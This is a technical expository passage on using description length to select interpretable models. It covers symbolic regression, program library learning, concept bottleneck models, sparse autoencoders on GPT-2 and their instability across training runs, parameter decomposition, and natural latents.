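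They compared the method with PySR, a popular program that looks for the point where extra complexity stops improving the fit much. The data were a constant, 31, plus noise, with three sample sizes and four noise levels. The Bayesian method identified a constant every time, while PySR, with its default settings, always chose something more complex. PySR's rule looks for a bend in the curve of error against complexity, but a constant is the simplest model, so it is at the end of the curve, where there can be no bend.

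No method can always find the true equation from noisy data. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much noise is too much by comparing the true equation with a constant. If the equation's values have variance V and the noise has variance s², the equation encodes n observations in about (n/2) log₂(1 + V/s²) fewer bits than the constant does. If the equation itself takes 30 more bits to state, then with 100 observations the constant gives the shorter total description once the noise's standard deviation is more than about 1.4 times that of the equation's values. With 400 observations, the threshold is about 3.0 times.

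This estimate is an upper bound because a third equation may win first. In one set of simulations with 100 observations, some other equation began to beat the true one when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Above 2, another equation beat the true one in nearly every data set.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also compared the best-scoring equation with a neural network. When the noise was high, both predicted new data about as well as possible. As the noise decreased, the equation's error kept falling, but the network's error stopped falling because the network still had to interpolate between data points. This is an advantage for readable models, but the main tests used data generated from equations drawn from the method's own prior. If no equation in the language is true, the best-scoring one may not predict better than a network.

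Short equations suit some real data. In *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models learned automatically*, Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues (2023) studied how many people travel within and between urban areas. Traditional gravity models are easy to interpret but only modestly accurate. The equations they learned from data resemble gravity models but predicted the flows more accurately overall than either the traditional models or deep learning models with thousands of parameters. In *A Bayesian machine scientist*, equations for friction in pipes also predicted better than Gaussian processes.

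The brightness data did not suit this language. Eureqa described them with a constant plus a product of two sine waves. The equation included neither the 11-year cycle nor the Maunder minimum, so although it was short and easy to read, a reader would have learned very little about the sun from it.

With real data, it is also common for many equations to have nearly the same description length. When the noise is low enough to find the true equation, these equations all resemble it. Near the noise level where the true equation can no longer be found, they can describe the same data in quite different ways, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that this seems to be the norm for real data. A Bayesian would predict by averaging over these equations, but nobody can read the average as a single law. Reporting only the best equation gives readers an explanation that may be barely better supported by the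 data than the next one.

### Routines that compression invents

A fixed language requires the designer to anticipate every useful part. In library learning, a program can add new parts to the language when they make its solutions shorter. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe, learns to write short programs for a collection of related tasks. It alternates between solving tasks and looking for fragments that its solutions share. A fragment becomes a new routine in the library if this reduces

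length of the library + Σ_tasks length of the program, using the library

For example, a program that edits words might need to recognise vowels. Without a routine for this, it has to include the expression (or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u')))), which contains nine symbols. Ten such programs would use 90 symbols for this expression. Defining it once and referring to it with one symbol in each program takes 19. Even with two programs, the total falls from 18 symbols to 11.

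New routines can use earlier ones. While learning to process lists of numbers, DreamCoder first created a routine for selecting items from a list. It used this routine in another that finds the largest number, and used that one in a third that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on, in a program with five calls to library routines. The same program in the original language had 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

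DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. The problems came from a competition, and under its more generous computing limits DreamCoder solved 84.3%. The best program in that competition had solved 82.4%, using parts that people had designed for each problem. In drawing pictures and building block towers, DreamCoder solved nearly all new tasks, while none of the alternatives, including a neural network trained to write programs, solved more than 60%.

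Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and a few general list operations. It learned 93% of them. It also created routines that nobody had given it, for adding vectors, finding their lengths and expressing inverse-square laws. It used the inverse-square routine for both gravity and electric force. The tasks came from physics students' revision sheets, though, so people had already chosen laws that are short to state in human concepts. With raw measurements, compression might produce much less familiar routines.

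The researchers recognised these routines by reading them, but other routines are harder to recognise. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, note that understanding a DreamCoder library can require expertise in both the subject and the programming notation. Their system uses a language model to help write programs and a faster compression program to find routines. The compression program named the vowel routine "fn_42". The language model solved fewer tasks when given a library of routines with numbered names like this, perhaps because the names hid what the code did.

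Grand and colleagues therefore added a step in which a language model is given each routine with examples of its use, and writes a name and a description. For example, it named fn_42 "vowel_regex". Later routines could build on this name, including one that finds consonants by searching for anything that is not a vowel, and replaces them. With the new names, the system solved more complex tasks than DreamCoder in text editing, reasoning about scenes, and drawing.

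The compression found the routine and the language model named it, but neither step guarantees that the name fits the routine. The routine covers anything that is not a vowel, so "consonant" is the right name only if the text contains only letters. If the text also contained digits, the routine would treat them as consonants too. This error is easier to find than a wrong name for a neuron, because a person can read the routine's whole definition instead of testing it on examples.

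### Concepts written as questions

Doctors' notes and photographs have no obvious equivalent of a periodic kernel. A concept bottleneck model handles them by first working out the values of a few concepts that people understand, then predicting only from those values. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, write each concept as a question, such as whether a note describes an elderly patient. The model then uses logistic regression, a weighted sum that a fixed function converts into a probability:

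P(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(θ₀ + Σ_k θ_k φ_k(x))

Here φ_k(x) is the answer to question k about note x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, θ₀ is −2, and the weights are 1.5 for being elderly and 1 for living alone. A patient who is both has a 62% chance of returning, and a patient who is neither has a 12% chance. A reader can see from the weights how each answer affects the prediction.

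Earlier models of this kind needed a list of concepts in advance. Feng and colleagues instead have a language model propose questions, and they use Bayesian inference to weigh sets of questions by their prior plausibility and how well they predict the labels. The description comes first and determines the variable's values, which is the reverse of how people name neurons. There is also less room for concept leakage because each answer is only a yes or a no.

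The variable still depends on how a person or language model answers the question. If the model labels every patient with a walking frame as elderly, the variable no longer matches its name. The score also can't distinguish "Is the patient elderly?" from "Is the patient retired?" if both questions have the same answer for every note.

### Does calling a node "rain" make it about rain?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that people greatly overestimate how much languages of named parts help with interpretability. His example is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows for direct influences. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model seems easy to understand, but it would make the same calculations if random strings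 replaced the variable names. The same diagram could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's work.

For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal variables correspond to in the world. We are no better at doing this for a node called "tree" in a logical or probabilistic model than for a neuron that seems to detect trees. He even sees the lack of labels in neural networks as an advantage, because it makes it obvious that we don't know what their parts mean.

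The scores support his point when the variables are latent. Suppose the records contain the season and the state of the pavement, but not rain or sprinkler use. Rain and sprinkler have the same arrows in the diagram, so they are as interchangeable as two classes in a mixture, and a fitting program might use the node called "sprinkler" to represent rain.

One reply is that labels often come with the data. If a rain gauge supplies the values for the node called "rain", the node is about rain, and the swap is no longer possible. A model's designer can also specify how each concept depends on the inputs. This answers the objection for observed variables and for latent variables that the designer has tied closely enough to observed ones, but not for variables that a program has added by itself.

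Mathematical parts are different because their meaning does not depend on a label. If somebody renamed PER "fn_42", anyone could still work out from its formula that it describes a repeating function. This is why the Automatic Statistician's sentences can be trusted to describe its model correctly. The program reported a period of 10.8 years and a constant between 1643 and 1716, without connecting either to sunspots. People who already knew some astronomy recognised them as the solar cycle and the Maunder minimum.

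Researchers who build models from programs also distinguish readable structure from informative names. Even without good names, a person can follow a program step by step and see how it reached a conclusion. Large models such as game engines and epidemic simulators can have this kind of structure too. They are too complicated for one person to know fully, but programmers can read and improve their parts. However, people wrote those programs, and nobody has shown that a system can infer something comparable from data and keep it equally readable. Even in programs written by people, variables sometimes stop matching their names, which is a common source of bugs.

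Size may matter more than the choice between networks and programs. One commenter on Wentworth's post agrees with his argument but considers the title too strong. If one model needs five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000 for the same task, the first is clearly easier to interpret, but a model with a trillion parameters is not clearly easier to interpret than one with a quadrillion. Models built from named parts are usually small today, but one that covered everything from the colour of tyres to methods for solving equations might have billions of parts inferred from data.

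The successes so far are at the small end of this range. The brightness model has eight terms, and DreamCoder's library for lists has about 20 new routines. These examples show that a good language can make a model readable without making its predictions worse, at least when a short description in that language fits the data well, but they are weak evidence about models of the whole world.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

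Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI models, has tried to use named parts on a much larger scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports results from language models trained on text that the company had annotated with a fixed list of more than 33,000 concepts. Each model represents its current state, just before it predicts the next token, as a sum:

state = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

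The output is a linear function of the state, so any token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Training combines the usual text prediction with other objectives, such as detecting the named concepts correctly and keeping them separate from the discovered ones. Training does not use description length to select concepts.

The company trained models using amounts of computation that ranged over a factor of about a thousand, and measured four properties: how accurately the model detects the named concepts, how separate the named and discovered parts are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the words each concept makes more likely match its name. By the company's measurements, all four improved with more computation. It also fitted curves to the smaller models' results to predict those of a model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the four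 results were close to the predictions, and the fourth was better than predicted.

Larger models mainly improved the detection and separation of concepts, while more training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room to represent many concepts, and that more text makes the meaning of those concepts more precise. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget who doubles one has to halve the other.

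These findings go against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret, but they are the company's own measurements of a part it trained to do well on them. A larger network unsurprisingly gets better at a labelling task included in its training. None of the four measures compares the models' text predictions with those of ordinary language models, or tests whether a concept is active on everything its name covers.

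With a fixed list, concept number 500 has the same intended meaning in every model, whatever the model's size or random initialization, so nobody has to search for it again after retraining. This applies only to the named concepts. People still have to work out what the discovered ones mean, as they would for any other network.

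## Describing a neural network's activations in few bits

Most language models have no built-in list of named concepts, so researchers look for meaningful variables after training. For each token of text, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2, the small model that many of these studies use, the list has 768 numbers. Researchers can treat these lists as data, propose latent variables that explain them, and rank the explanations by description length. The ranking doesn't affect the network's predictions because the network is already trained.

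### From activations to a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each list of activations x from a few entries of a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which calculates a strength for every feature, and a decoder, which adds up the dictionary entries in proportion to those strengths:

z = σ(Ax + a)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D + b

Each entry dᵢ is a list of 768 numbers that represents a direction in activation space, and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. A ReLU autoencoder replaces negative values with zero, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values. Suppose the only active features are one for German things, with strength 3, and one for scientists, with strength 2. The decoder then adds three times the German entry, twice the scientist entry, and the constant b.

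Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

where the first term is the squared error and S grows with the number or strength of the active features. A network can store far more than 768 concepts in 768 numbers if few of them are active at once, so the dictionary usually has many thousands of entries. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, and people name the features afterwards.

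### Why sparsity alone rewards wider dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A network represents circles, squares and triangles, each of which is red, green or blue. A dictionary with three colour features and three shape features needs two active features for each object, while a dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", needs only one. Both reproduce the activations equally well, so the nine combinations score better on a criterion that counts only errors and active features, although they add no information.

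Under the same criterion, the dictionary would keep growing until it had a separate entry for every list of activations in the data. One active feature would then reproduce each list without error, but the dictionary would be a copy of the data.

### An explanation as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing the count of active features with description length. Their explanation is a two-part message. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the feature strengths for each token. With enough tokens the second part dominates, so they leave the decoder out of their calculations. If L features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most

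L × (B + log₂ D)

The log₂ D bits identify which feature is active, so each active feature takes more bits to identify in a wider dictionary. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, each active feature takes 21.6 bits and each token takes 1,405. The formula is an upper bound partly because it includes bits for the order in which the features are listed. Leaving out the order would save 302 bits per token.

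Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying one entry takes 1,999 bits. The formula Ayonrinde and colleagues use adds 7 bits to this, giving 2,006, which is still more than the autoencoder's 1,405. They report the total as 13,993 bits, but that is 1,999 multiplied by 7. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the other two codes are exact.

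A fair comparison has to hold the error fixed. They therefore define the minimal description length for an error tolerance ε:

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(autoencoder), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε

To find the autoencoder with the shortest code, a researcher chooses a tolerance ε, trains many autoencoders that meet it, and rounds the strengths as coarsely as ε allows. The researcher then calculates the length of each code and compares them.

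### Choosing a dictionary size for GPT-2

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2. The table applies the formula, with 7 bits per strength, to five of them:

| Features in dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Bits for features | Extra bits for error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 482 | 1,066 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 198 | 1,056 |
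| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | 85 | 1,011 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 33 | 991 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 0 | 1,035 |

The smallest dictionary has the shortest code for its features but more than twice the error of the largest. One way to compare them fairly is to also count the bits needed to transmit the remaining error. With a simple Gaussian code for all 768 numbers, multiplying the error by r adds 384 log₂ r bits. The fifth column shows these extra bits relative to the largest dictionary.

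By this calculation, the dictionary with 49,152 features gives the shortest total of all eight sizes. Its decoder adds little to that total because, at 8 bits per number, it takes about 302 million bits, or about one bit for each of the 300 million training tokens. But the result depends on the code for the error. If an error of 2.72 were good enough, the best choice would be the dictionary with 768 features, which meets that tolerance with the fewest bits.

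### Independent additivity

A short code can be impossible to interpret. Suppose feature 12 meant "French" when feature 40 was active and "past tense" otherwise. A decoder that allowed such combinations might compress the activations further, but nobody could tell what feature 12 meant without checking the other features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs to check.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, independent additivity. The explanation e of several features together must be approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

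e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

For words, the sum is a list, as when "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" together describe one object. For activations it is ordinary addition, so a sparse autoencoder's decoder meets the requirement, while an arbitrary nonlinear decoder does not. The requirement limits which explanations can be expressed before any are scored, much as the grammar of kernels did for time series.

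It also changes the score, because the sender must now encode each feature separately. For features that are simply on or off, the cost is the sum of H(pᵢ), where pᵢ is how often feature i is on and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Consider two properties, A and B, each present in 10% of cases. An autoencoder can have one feature for each. Or it can split them into three features that never occur together, "A only", "B only" and "both". The split version always has fewer active features on average, but its code is not always shorter:

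| How often A and B occur together | Two features | Three features | One joint code for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits | 0.938 bits |
| 5% of cases (correlated) | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits | 0.848 bits |

Minimizing description length therefore keeps A and B whole when they are independent and adds a feature for "both" when they often coincide, which is more sensible than always splitting them. However, this preference comes from the requirement to encode features separately, since a joint code would take the same number of bits under either division.

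Description length, at least in its simplified form, does not solve the problem of the blue squares. If the nine combinations are equally common, six separate features take 5.51 bits per object and nine combined ones take 4.53. The combined features' only disadvantage in this example is that their larger dictionary takes more bits to describe, which the simplified calculation leaves out. The savings would offset three extra entries, each of 768 numbers at 8 bits per number, after about 19,000 objects. With 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, it would take more than four billion objects to offset the 998,000 extra entries. The combined features could also lose their advantage if the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, since one strength cannot encode both.

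### Strokes of handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the selection method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features to reach the same average squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each non-zero strength to about 5 bits changed this error by about 0.0001.

Autoencoders with small dictionaries and many active features had long codes because they had to transmit many feature strengths. Their features were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns covering the image. Autoencoders with very large dictionaries and few active features also had long codes, because identifying each feature took many bits. Their features looked like whole digits from the collection. An autoencoder between these extremes had the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that could be part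 of several digits.

This is the clearest case in which description length selected variables that people find meaningful. But the researchers judged the features by looking at them and did not ask other people to name them or to make predictions with them. Handwritten digits are also in fact made of strokes. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues only calculated illustrative code lengths and did not use the method to choose a dictionary.

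### Feature absorption

A dictionary may contain a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", and a specific one, such as "lion". Since "lion" starts with L, training can reduce the number of active features by adding the general feature's direction to the "lion" feature's direction and leaving the general feature off, which is called feature absorption. The general feature still seems to fit its name, but a reader can't predict from the name that it is inactive on "lion".

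Whether description length prevents absorption depends on the code. Suppose half of all objects are animals and half of the animals are birds:

| Features and code | Active on average | Bits per object |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if it is an animal | 0.75 | 1.50 |

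With separate codes, the absorbed version is both shorter and sparser. The last row uses a tree, in which the sender mentions birds only after saying that the object is an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the tree always has a shorter code than the two exclusive features. The tree keeps "animal" active on every animal and still satisfies independent additivity, because people can understand each tree separately. Selecting by the number of active features would never favor the tree. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building autoencoders with this structure, which standard ones lack.

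### Training again from another random start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether two sparse autoencoders would learn the same features, much as a zoologist might fit a mixture model twice to check whether the same classes of skulls appear. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on a layer of Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

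The researchers matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if both its encoder directions and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. With nine random starts, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%.

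Many of the unshared features were still easy to name. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest match in the other autoencoder was active on fragments of words. Someone who trained only that autoencoder would probably not have known that the citation feature existed.

The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between runs, because absorption becomes more common when fewer features are active, while the disagreement shrinks.

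Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated training 96 times on GPT-2 with 16,384 features, 64 of them active, to estimate how often each feature recurs, again using a similarity of 0.7 but comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell to about 8% and then stopped falling.

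Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones. This was true even though the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

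However, the unstable features of one run, taken together, covered much the same space as those of another. This resembles the model of test scores, in which the data determine the plane of the two factors but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that ambiguous axes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models.

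They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any of the features were stable, yet automated tests could still give their descriptions high scores. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that tests of the descriptions miss.

One way to get more repeatable features is to collect them from several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicates, initialized a new autoencoder with the features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. Compared with a standard autoencoder, the new one had more stable features and explained nearly as much variance. They did not show that a single run could achieve the same result. Others have tried to get repeatable features by tying dictionary entries to the data, training on text that the model itself generated, or ordering the features so that the first few must reconstruct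 the activations on their own.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries often split a feature into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, became three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If splitting were the only difference between sizes, a small dictionary would be a coarse version of a large one.

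Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between dictionaries. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary reduces the smaller one's error, the feature carries information that the smaller one lacks. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

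They then looked for smaller parts within the features of a large dictionary. They trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the dictionary's 49,152 entries instead of on activations. It described each entry using about four of its features. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time.

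Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary entries, so the parts it found for "Einstein" omit much of what distinguishes that feature. Still, size 49,152 gave the shortest total code in the GPT-2 calculation above, so a description-length criterion could select a dictionary whose features people can break down further.

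### Whether the shortest code is the most repeatable

Nobody appears to have measured this directly. Gerasimov and colleagues compare stability with sparsity and explained variance, but not with description length. Their results do allow a rough calculation. All the autoencoders in the table have 16,384 features, so at 7 bits per strength each active feature takes 21 bits. JumpReLU is a type in which each feature has its own learned threshold for becoming active. The rows are in pairs that explain nearly the same share of the variance:

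| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Bits per token | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 609 | 62.4% |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 1,302 | 81.0% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 1,008 | 56.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 1,218 | 62.0% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 1,680 | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 1,953 | 60.2% |

In every pair, the autoencoder with the shorter code has fewer stable features. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one layer of one model and the formula ignores that some features are much more common than others. A proper test would calculate the actual code lengths and compare many autoencoders at the same error. But there is no reason to assume that the shortest code gives the features most likely to reappear from a different random start. If several sets of axes within a plane give codes of almost the same length, which set appears can depend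 on the random start.

Some of this instability may arise because a concept occupies a curved surface, which a standard dictionary has to cover with many separate directions. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latent variables that are quadratic functions of the activations:

zᵢ = Σ_j c_ij (w_j · x)²

One such variable can respond to a whole circle or ellipsoid. For example, one found in the language model Qwen 3.5 responds to years. Dooms and colleagues point out that description length needs a well-defined way to measure the length of the explanation, separate from the data, and that polynomials provide one. They did not use it to select their models. When they changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual variables agreed by 15% to 50%, while the spaces they covered agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties.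 Although this experiment varied the penalty rather than the random start, it shows the same contrast between a repeatable space and changeable variables.

### Decomposing the weights

A dictionary of activations describes what a network represents, but not how its weights calculate one representation from another. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply description length to the weights instead. They write all the weights θ of a trained network as a sum of components:

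θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Suppose one component stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the network's answers about the sky and nothing else, even if the component is spread over several layers. The aim is to minimise the description length of the components the network uses on each input.

Training uses three penalties toward this aim. The components must add up to the original weights. On each input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each component must also be simple, meaning that its matrices should have low rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output.

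Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose correct components they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then recovers them. Its weight matrix has five columns, each of which matters only when the corresponding input is active, so there should be one component per column. A singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, could find at most two components. The new method found all five, with an average cosine similarity to the true columns of 0.998, though the components were about 11% too small. For a network that compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 7% too small.

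Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function. This was more common when the neurons were split between two layers.

The method was impractical for larger networks because every component was as big as the whole network. It also worked only if the researchers chose nearly the right number of active components in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) solved both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They use only rank-one components, so a component of a 768 by 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A small network predicts each component's importance for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A component with an importance of 0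 can therefore be fully present, partly present or absent without changing the output. A penalty keeps the importance values low. The new method recovered the right components in all the earlier test networks and in two where the original version had failed.

Random trials can miss the one combination of removals that breaks the network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the training procedure searches for the most damaging combination. The researchers applied it to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They report that the resulting components were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They also used the components to manually edit the part of the model that predicts emotions.

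The components split less than the transcoders' features did, as expected from the removal test. Suppose a dictionary had separate components for the letter P in legal texts and in poems, and both read the same direction. On a legal text, the component for poems would also respond to the letter, so removing it would change the output. The method would then count both components as important and penalize the split more than a single component for P.

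*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes the connection with dictionaries of activations explicit. It describes the output of a weight matrix as

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Component c reads from the direction v_c, writes to the direction u_c, and contributes only when its importance g_c is above zero. The formula closely resembles a sparse autoencoder's decoder, with u_c as the dictionary entry.

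These methods use penalties as proxies for the length of the full message in bits, which none of them calculates, and researchers choose how much each penalty counts. Tying the components to the network's actual weights rules out many explanations that would reproduce the activations by a different calculation, but it also makes the components specific to that network. A successor will have different weights, and the decomposition provides no way to match its components to the old ones.

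## Latent variables that every model of the same data must determine

Two models with the same score can use quite different latent variables, but both may have to represent some of the same information. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which they must.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of the same data. The data come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements from two places. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible dataset, but their models' latent variables may have nothing obvious in common. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that each agent's latent variables fully explain the connection between the parts, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given those variables.

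Alice wants to be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that her latent variable is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his variable can in principle work out hers. Most identifiability theorems provide such guarantees by restricting the candidate models. Here the restriction is on Alice's variable instead, and Bob may use any model that meets the two assumptions.

### Mediation and redundancy

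A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, two batches of flips of the same bent coin are correlated, because many heads in the first batch suggest many in the second. But someone who already knows the coin's bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between them.

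A latent variable is redundant if each part of the data is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows it. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

Real variables usually meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let H(Λ | X) be the average number of bits needed to tell someone the value of Λ if they already know X. Let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the average number of bits that knowing X₁ saves in describing X₂ to someone who already knows Λ. The approximate conditions are

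I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that another variable, Λ′, is redundant. For any fixed value of Λ, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ. In the approximate case, the errors simply add up:

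H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

It follows that every mediator determines a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A natural latent also determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. They are isomorphic, meaning they carry the same information under different labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

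This gives Alice her guarantee. If her variable is a natural latent, Bob's must determine it, because his latent variables mediate.

No weaker condition would give the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's variable is a function of every possible mediator, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so it is redundant. Since it also mediates, it is a natural latent. This argument depends on allowing Bob such clumsy models, and a weaker condition might be enough for Alice if she knew more about how his model works.

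### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol's coin is equally likely to have any bias from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the majorities in the two batches differ only about 1.8% of the time, mostly when the bias is close to one half. Someone who has seen only the second batch would need an average of 0.058 bits to learn the majority in the first.

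With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias needs at most about 0.12 bits to learn the first majority. Treating the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The actual amount is about 0.041 bits.

Neither the majority nor the bias is an exact natural latent. The majority doesn't mediate between batches, because we can predict about 900 heads in the next batch after seeing 900 in this one, but not from knowing only that most flips were heads. The bias isn't exactly redundant, because no finite number of flips determines it.

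*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) finds that the second batch adds half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias, however long the batches are. The second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds ½ log₂ 2 bits. This half-bit error is modest but not negligible compared with the 4.4 bits or so that the first 1,000 flips provide about the bias. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so the error for two long runs of rolls would be about 2.5 bits.

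### Temperature

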